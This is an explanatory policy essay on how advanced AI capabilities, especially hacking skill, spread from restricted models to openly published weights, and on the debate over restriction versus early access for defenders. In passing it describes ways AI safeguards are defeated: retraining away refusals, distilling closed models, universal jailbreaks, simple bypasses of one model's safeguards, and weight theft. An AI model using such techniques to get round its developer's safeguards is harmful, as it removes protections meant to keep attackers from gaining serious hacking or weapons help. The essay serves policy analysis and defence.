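# The gap between restricted and general availability of advanced AI capabilities, and how their spread could be managed

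## How a capability spreads from one developer to everyone

New artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities usually appear first in the most advanced models of one or two companies. At first, availability is restricted to the company itself and users it has chosen or vetted. Other developers then reach the same level, and eventually somebody publishes a model that anyone can download and run. The capability is then generally available, meaning that anyone can get it cheaply and without vetting. The gap is the time between a capability's first demonstration in a restricted model and its general availability. It matters most for capabilities that can do serious damage, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, because it gives the people at risk time to prepare before most potential attackers have the same tools.

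People who work on AI policy disagree about how to use the time before a restricted capability becomes widely available. Some would keep a dangerous capability restricted for as long as they can, others would give it to defenders first, others favour wide and early release, and a fourth group objects to companies making the choice at all. Most of the evidence they argue over comes from cybersecurity in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld a model for months because of its skill at hacking. Each position depends on how, and how quickly, a capability spreads from one developer to everyone else.

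### Closed models and open weights

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training, which sets those numbers, is the expensive step. Running the model once costs very little by comparison, so anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips has the capability.

With a closed model, the file stays on servers that the developer controls or approves. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers back. The developer can therefore monitor requests, block some of them, close an account or switch the model off. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own or rented machines, and change it.

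Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, because taking down the original download does not affect the copies other people already have. Most safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, also stop being effective. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a private copy runs without them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can remove them with a little more training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, makes both points in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), while crediting open weights with real benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can withdraw it the same day, but a publisher of open weights has to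 judge the danger correctly before release, including the danger from uses that other people may take a year to discover.

### The stages of availability

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. The earliest stage is internal use, when only the developer's staff can run the model and outsiders may not know the capability exists. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks and found thousands of previously unknown software flaws with it before Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model in April.

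The developer next gives access to partners it invites individually. In April these were mostly large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. Access for vetted users is broader because anyone may apply, though the developer checks who applicants are and what they want the model for. Since October 2026 Anthropic has run such a programme for security professionals, with three tiers of access and looser filters than ordinary customers get.

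General release with safeguards is harder to classify, because everyone can use the model while its dangerous capability stays restricted for as long as the safeguards hold. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use from June 2026, was the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. When a request touched on hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At launch, outside bug hunters had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for any restricted request, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aimed to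 make them slow and costly enough to catch.

The last stage is the release of open weights, which in practice is when general availability begins. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) compares the end of the process to a market in corn or crude oil, where one seller's product is as good as another's. A company's rules on misuse bind only the people who use its model, so they constrain very little once an equivalent is available elsewhere.

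These stages describe what happens to a model, but the gap concerns a capability. A leading developer (one that reaches the capability first) can keep its model at the partner stage indefinitely, but the capability still becomes generally available when a following developer (one that reaches it later) publishes something equivalent.

### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of why this keeps happening. A developer invests an amount of money, *i*, which buys a number of training operations, or compute, *b* = *h*(*i*), where *h* represents how much calculation a dollar buys on current hardware. The operations produce performance *p* = *a*(*b*), where *a* represents how well current algorithms turn calculation into results. Combining the two steps gives *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

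The amount of calculation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled roughly every two years, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. In one of the paper's examples, training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

As AI development becomes more efficient, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The same improvement produces both effects, so a leader who discovers a better training method and shares it advances the frontier while helping followers reach the previous one.

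The paper follows a hypothetical "Capability X" through three kinds of developer: one that spends very heavily, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small academic group. At the start, nobody can train a model with X. After one round of improvement, only the heavy spender can. The company can after a second round, and the individual or small group after a third. By then the heavy spender is far past X and may have discovered a Capability Y that nobody else has seen.

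This pattern applies whether X is useful or harmful. Dangerous capabilities such as skilled hacking probably require high general performance, so the biggest spenders should develop them first, and everyone else should then gain them through the access effect. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions. A small group could build a specialised and hazardous biological tool, since AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same period. Leading developers can also fail to notice a dangerous capability in their own model until after its release.

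The basic model wrongly assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone shares equally in each improvement, and that developers have only what they train themselves. Leaders have raised their spending steeply. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times more efficient each year, a leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, while that of a follower on a fixed budget grows threefold. This widens the leader's advantage without making existing capabilities more expensive to reproduce. Secrecy also slows followers down. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4. However, followers benefit from being able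 to download, copy or steal what they did not train.

Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Reading handwritten digits has been a solved problem since the early 2000s, and having the biggest computer in the world no longer helps with it. If a dangerous task has a similar limit, followers will eventually match leaders on it.

### How fast the cost falls

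How fast a capability spreads depends on the factor by which its cost falls each year. If a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears and the cost falls threefold a year, it will cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three, and $1 million after about 4.2. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it will reach $1 million in two years. A hundredfold fall like this takes log(100)/log(*r*) years, where *r* is the yearly factor.

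*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) has the newest collection of measured rates. In its most direct measurement, the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, fell by a factor of 3.22 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The 90% confidence interval is 1.54 to 6.75. Raw prices have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. They fall faster partly because developers now spend extra on training to get models that are cheap to run.

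Running costs matter to anyone who wants to use a capability at scale, but training costs matter more for its spread to new developers, and estimates of how fast they fall vary widely. The same paper reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language ability halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a fall of about 2.7 times a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and put the best guess at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median near tenfold by direct observation, but its individual cases range from 2 to 400 times, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from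 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. It counts only the models that reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model.

| Yearly fall in training cost | From $100 million to $10 million | From $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
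| 60× (MIRI) | 7 months | 13 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's approach tracks the least compute needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached. This matches the situation of followers, who have better data and can learn from other developers' models. But the approach fits lines to a small number of models, and Epoch AI notes that such fits have occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year and, in one case, more than 200 million. Developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, and the published estimates largely miss improvements in the later phases of training, which now matter a great deal. Threefold a year looks like a cautious assumption and tenfold a reasonable central one. Most of these rates count only the number of operations and don't include savings from cheaper chips. If the price of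 calculation also halves every two years, the 4.2 years in the example become about 3.2.

Small developers may gain less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If this pattern holds, a hobbyist would see only a fraction of a large company's efficiency gain. But the experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the conclusions about real models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

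A capability becomes generally available once at least one developer willing to publish the weights can afford to train a model that has it. Hobbyists can then download the model, so their own training budgets don't matter. Some of the developers who publish weights have large budgets, which shortens the wait. In the example, a follower with $10 million would wait one year at the tenfold rate, and one with $50 million would wait less than four months. This helps to explain why AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, much less than the years it would take for the cost to fall to $1 million.

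### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Falling costs affect some policies much more than others. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target focuses on the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do. For example, a government that wants to know how close the field is to human-level AI can concentrate on the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target covers every model, old or new, that has a particular ability. Toner's examples are the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The number of places to watch for such an ability grows every year as costs fall.

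Toner, a researcher in AI policy, illustrates the problem with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors need to watch only mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and inspections become both more intrusive and less effective. Real nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner thinks AI does. A capability that at first needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

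Export controls can plausibly limit who assembles a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they do nothing about a person with eight. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute have the same weakness. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as training becomes more efficient, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same danger, until eventually the relevant training runs fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. It cites estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

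Misuse by criminals or terrorists is mostly a fixed-capability problem. A model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so after better models appear, unless someone has fixed the network. Toner therefore treats the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Some people respond that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the newest model can hold off attackers with an older one. Toner agrees in some cases and counts defending this way as one use of the buffer.

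### Four routes, and how much warning each gives

A capability can spread beyond its first developer through independent development, distillation, deliberate release, theft, or leaks. People outside the companies get much more notice of some of these than of others.

Independent development is an example of the access effect. Followers train their own models with their own compute, and they usually announce them. The trend in costs gives a rough forecast of when followers will catch up, and each follower's previous model gives a better one. Even the better forecast is imprecise, because efficiency gains come in jumps. In the later conference version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) list several separate inventions behind the falling cost of image recognition. Outsiders can make a forecast only if they know that the capability exists, but followers keep getting closer even when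 a leader uses a model only internally and tells nobody.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower learns from finished answers and skips much of the expensive work of discovery. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed about 3% of the compute. Distillation can begin as soon as outsiders can query a model, so a general release with safeguards opens this route even if the developer keeps the weights private. The leader may notice suspicious patterns in its traffic. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had already identified large-scale distillation attempts, and it built Fable 5's classifiers to divert them. Everyone else learns of a successful attempt when the copy appears, which is earlier than the cost trend would suggest.

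A developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights can choose how much notice to give. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November, which gave outsiders a few weeks to test the model before anyone could download it. A developer can also publish weights without notice, or without knowing what the model can do.

Theft or a leak spreads a capability without warning. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of model weights. The thief gets the leading developer's current model without the filters around it and without waiting for costs to fall, and the victim may not notice for some time. If the theft happened while the model was still only in internal use, hostile actors would have the capability before any defender had heard of it.

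Diffusion is orderly when the people exposed to a capability learn about it early, defenders can use it or prepare for it before attackers have it, and each widening of access follows some check on the one before. It is disorderly when it happens without this notice or sequence, before those people have prepared. Theft is disorderly almost by definition, and a planned release is the easiest to keep orderly. Independent development and distillation can be either. Diffusion is still disorderly if everyone expected another developer to catch up but hospitals and power companies did nothing with the warning.

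### From GPT-2 to Mythos

The main precedent for staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model's fluent text for propaganda and spam, so it published the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. While the full version was still private, four research institutions studied possible misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

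By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some had adopted staged release themselves, so developers stayed partly coordinated for half a year even though others had the capability. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that motivated actors could build such models without any release. By then, other developers had published larger models. The apparent lack of misuse is weak evidence that staged release works, because GPT-2 was not reliable enough to be of much use to a propagandist. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more coherent.

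OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release by model size, publishing weights at each step that it could not take back. In 2026, Anthropic instead staged access by user and kept the weights, so it could withdraw access later. It did so in June, when US export controls forced it to suspend its two newest models for some weeks.

The spread began on 7 April, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon proliferate. Models that are at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview are now called Mythos-class models. Two months after that release, Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model with safeguards to the public as Fable, and kept the Mythos name for the restricted version. The prices below are per million input tokens and per million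 output tokens (tokens are fragments of words).

| Date in 2026 | Open to everyone, with safeguards | Restricted | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | none | Mythos Preview, for chosen partners | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for existing partners | $10 / $50 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners | $10 / $50 (Fable) |
| 6 October | no change | Mythos 5.1, for security professionals who apply, in three tiers | no change announced |
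| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations that apply | $8 / $40 |

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*, and Mythos 5 came back first for a set of US organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the restricted model in the September pair was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the same division. Both versions used one underlying model, which was open to all users with safeguards, and organisations with a beneficial use could apply for access to the rest of its abilities. By then the price of the restricted version had fallen by about two thirds in seven months, although the model had improved.

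Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that same month. AISI tested the model on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), and it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for its partners in June.

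## The case for keeping the capability restricted

Some people think a capability with catastrophic uses should never become generally available. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They borrow the term "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy to mean keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. They treat rivalry between great powers as a different problem and propose a separate remedy for it.

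### Why deny access at all

Supporters of restriction argue first that advanced models will let small groups do harm on a scale that used to require a state. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar group could do far more harm with AI, because a model could help it design a pathogen, find the materials and plan the release. They make the same claim about attacks on infrastructure. An attacker who made digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

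The case for restriction also depends on some groups attempting attacks. Aum Shinrikyo did. If AI makes attacks harder to trace, the threat of retaliation will deter fewer people. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI developers and government testing institutes now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, though this is weak evidence of how many groups are trying.

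One successful attack may be enough for a catastrophe, especially with a pathogen that spreads by itself. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The figure averages a small chance of an enormous loss. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so an extra 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that size amounts to 30,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt puts the extra chance somewhat higher, and reaching 100,000 takes a chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. The estimate depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists exist, which nobody knows well.

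None of this would justify restriction if the same models helped defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses should spread widely if it favours defenders. If it favours attackers, they argue that governments should limit its spread when the harm could become catastrophic, but that the right policy is debatable when the harm would stay local. They put engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure in the class to restrict. Power and water systems often run software that operators can't stop to update, or whose maker has gone out of business, so known flaws go unpatched for years. The paper makes an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. Under this rule, the case for restricting hacking ability depends on how much damage an attacker can do through the systems that are slow to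 patch.

A government can deter another government by threatening retaliation. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would limit what they can do.

### Chips, secrets and safeguards

The paper's plan for denying access has three pillars: compute security, information security and AI security. Toner calls the last of these AI safeguards.

Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is and keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the declared chips with those on site and check that owners scrap the chips they report as obsolete. Changes to a chip's built-in software could add further controls, such as shutting the chip down if somebody moves it without permission. The chip can tell which country it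 is in from the time signals take to arrive from several known points. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these chip features to reduce smuggling without ending it. They focus on chips because officials can count them, and because the compute used to train a model correlates at over 95% with its performance on standard tests.

Information security aims to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders from stealing model weights and research ideas. Developers would limit which employees can reach the weights and vet those employees more thoroughly, and governments would share intelligence about likely thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the best foreign intelligence services would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They worry more about developers publishing weights than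 about a rival state stealing them, because published weights also reach the people most likely to build a bioweapon. They therefore propose an international agreement never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

AI security covers models that the public uses through a developer's servers. It combines trained refusals and filters with "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. Virologists with a legitimate need could get past some of these safeguards by verifying their identity. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if its model helped someone cause mass harm. The paper recommends this kind of liability over licensing because good practice changes too quickly for regulators to set it out in rules.

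Each part of the plan depends on the others. Filters on a company's servers don't restrict people running a leaked copy of its model, and well-guarded weights are little help if somebody else can train an equivalent model. Only chip controls address that possibility, so the whole plan is vulnerable if they weaken.

### Recent calls to hold back dangerous weights

The most recent advocates mostly ask for a narrower restriction, that developers not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Papadatos argues that attackers adapt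 faster than their targets, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, strengthened the case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Their figures matter most for unskilled attackers, because a skilled one could retrain the model to remove its refusals.

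Anthropic calls for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the tests would have to be global, with China taking part. He also points out that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would do little about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But a test restricts a capability only if models that fail it can't be released, and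 open-weight models have to be blocked before their weights are published.

Some developers of open-weight models accept part of this case. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) favours staged release, in which the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had given only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, though the weights were public by mid-September. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users. For now each developer decides for itself, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly.

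### Toner's objection

Toner accepts that advanced AI could make mass harm much easier, that some people will attempt it, that current defences can't reliably stop them and that one attack could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the way to manage the danger, arguing that misuse requires a fixed level of capability and that the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

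Her imaginary world, in which a bomb needs less uranium every year and inspections have to spread ever wider, challenges the comparison behind the chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Actual uranium controls work because a bomb needs a substantial amount of it, and that amount has not collapsed over time. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given level of AI performance, so the strong correlation between compute and performance doesn't answer her.

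Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and could eventually be done with eight chips in a basement. By a rough calculation, reaching that point would take about 8.6 years if the number of chips needed fell threefold a year, and about 4.1 years if it fell tenfold, assuming the same type of chip and length of training. Small developers may benefit less from new algorithms, which would lengthen these times, while faster chips would shorten them. Over that period, inspectors would have to extend their checks from a few companies to universities, then to small businesses and finally to private homes. They would also miss more each year, because the number of places to search would grow faster than they could search them.

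Publishing a model's weights makes its use harder to control, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few chips, and that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Controlling the use of a dangerous model after its release would mean monitoring even small clusters.

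Toner concludes that a serious attempt at indefinite nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She would rather use the gap as an adaptation buffer, but she thinks catastrophic attacks may happen anyway if several new threats arrive within a few years or if infrastructure operators prove very hard to reform. Supporters of indefinite restriction can fairly cite this risk as a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't make the controls enforceable.

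### What a temporary delay achieves

One reply to Toner is that a delay can be worth having even if it ends. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long an attacker denied one model would take to build, steal or download a substitute. If attackers find substitutes at a constant average rate of *λ* per year, the chance that an attacker still lacks the capability after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, or an average wait of a little over a year. Their chance of still lacking the capability is 39% after one year, 15% after two and less than 1% after five. A permanent restriction would therefore add little to a two-year one against these attackers.

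Less capable attackers have almost no way to find a substitute on their own, so restriction can keep the capability from them almost completely until a developer publishes an equivalent model.

Commey also compares permanent control with a temporary policy of giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later. With the paper's baseline values, the temporary policy does better, with publication after 1.72 years. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent control was best in 18.3% and the temporary policy in 31.3%, while immediate open release, with or without safeguards, was best in the rest. Permanent control was best in 38.2% of cases in the quarter where misuse by unskilled attackers was most severe, but in only 2.5% where it was least severe. It also did better when sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes, though it was still best in 12.9% of cases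 in the quarter where they were fastest. These percentages are not probabilities, and permanent control's share varied between 7.7% and 32.3% when the range of assumptions was changed.

Another reply is that controls on large computing clusters still slow followers. Toner agrees that chip export controls can limit who builds such clusters, and this helps more against misuse than her basement example suggests. Terrorists and criminals rarely train advanced models. They wait for a well-funded follower to publish one, so slowing a handful of followers also delays everyone who depends on them. Anthropic similarly argues that restricting chip sales to China would indirectly reduce the risk of misuse. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The delay lasts as long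 as training a model with the capability takes a large cluster.

Toner has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent China from stealing US models and give defenders time to adapt. Many are at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about terrorists, and they expect progress to be so fast that the restrictions would matter only briefly. She agrees with much of this but objects to how they present it, because arguing from terrorism alone makes them sound as if they support permanent surveillance.

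Keeping the capability restricted for even a year or two would be hard. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking. A leading developer can't triple that lag by holding back its own model, so the developers behind it would have to hold back theirs too, or something would have to slow them down.

### Restriction without an end date

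Toner's objection to indefinite restriction holds only if training keeps getting cheaper. *The Closing Window* accepts that training is getting cheaper and proposes an international agreement to stop the cause. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which may be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends nonproliferation to secret training methods and to the data that improves AI. If leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders could learn only what the open-source community already knew, which would perhaps be several months behind the leading groups.

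This is the only version of indefinite restriction that answers the objection, and it requires far more than the three pillars do. It also faces an argument from Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. *The Closing Window* relies on verification and cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. It concedes that secret state programmes would be hard to rule out, and that rules for human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

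It also differs in its main concern, which is future systems that could threaten humanity as a whole or help build others that do. A policy with that aim can leave existing open-weight models alone. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants to stop frontier development and argues that this doesn't require banning open weights. danielms works for a company that serves such models, but the distinction between existing models and future systems holds regardless.

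Toner's objection rules out indefinite restriction aimed only at misuse while training costs keep falling, but a time-limited restriction is still defensible if somebody uses the time. Indefinite restriction could also be defensible for capabilities that nobody has yet published if it limited research too, and if the major powers agreed to this and could verify one another's compliance. For hacking at the level of Mythos 5, either kind of restriction would have had to take effect before November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

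## The case for giving defenders access first

A temporary restriction achieves little unless the people at risk use the time to prepare. Supporters of early access for defenders expect a dangerous capability to spread whatever its first developer does, so they want the people who write, run and repair important systems to have it some months before attackers do.

### When the adaptation buffer opens and closes

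Toner's adaptation buffer runs from when experts can clearly forecast a capability to when it is widely available. A clear forecast can come before any model has the capability, so defenders can start preparing before the gap begins. If experts forecast a capability four months before its first demonstration, and the gap then lasts six months, defenders have ten months to prepare.

Toner supports gaining time by forecasting capabilities earlier and by slightly delaying their spread. For forecasting, AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. She also values the existing delay, in which the newest models stay private and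 open equivalents follow months or years later.

A month's warning before a capability is first demonstrated helps defenders differently from a month's delay between that demonstration and general release. Organisations can use the warning for slow work such as training staff or replacing equipment that nobody can patch. They can't use the model to search their own code for the flaws it can find until the model exists, so that work has to wait for the delay.

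The buffer can also end early. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports a milder effect, in which existing models hack better when given better supporting software and more computing time per task. It concludes that safeguards can't wait for a single future threshold.

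Toner suggests using the time to do much more than give defenders a model. She would teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and help them rework their security. She would also encourage companies to build each new AI capability into widely used security software before attackers can get the capability, and plan for recovery after a major attack. She offers these ideas as sketches, since she is not a security specialist.

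### Differential access

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) develop this into a programme for cybersecurity. Both have worked on AI security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In a 2025 report, they coined the term "differential access" for a strategy of shaping who can use advanced AI hacking capabilities, so that defenders have the largest possible advantage over attackers. Keeping a model away from attackers increases that advantage only if defenders can use the model.

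The argument for giving defenders a head start is that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. A software maker has to test each patch in case it breaks something else, and the organisations that run the software have to test it again. This testing matters because a faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024. If attackers get a powerful model on the same day as defenders, they can exploit flaws before the patches are tested and installed.

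The 2025 report proposed small coalitions between AI developers and the companies whose software many others depend on. It named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples, and all three became partners in Project Glasswing the following April. Ee and Kraprayoon now think such coalitions are too small. They want a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. They divide the work into triage, translation and distribution.

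Triage means deciding whom to help first. A government could start with cloud companies and security contractors, because each protects many customers, or with power, water, transport and communications, because their failure does the most harm. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider recovery time. A well-protected power grid may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Shared components deserve early attention too. The four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, which many sectors use.

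Translation means adapting a general model into a tool that a hospital or water company can run. National laboratories could supply digital twins, working software copies of industrial control systems, so that engineers can test a defensive tool without endangering a real plant. Operators would report problems, and the tool would get more freedom to act as it proved reliable. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them.

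Distribution means getting the finished tools to organisations with few security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work on site, perhaps through a national service scheme. They expect the market to be slow to reach these organisations, because hospitals, ports and utilities are a small, fragmented group of customers that can't outbid banks for security experts.

### Project Glasswing

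Anthropic chose Glasswing's first 50 or so members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Members could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and to rehearse attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised a public report within 90 days so other organisations could learn from the work.

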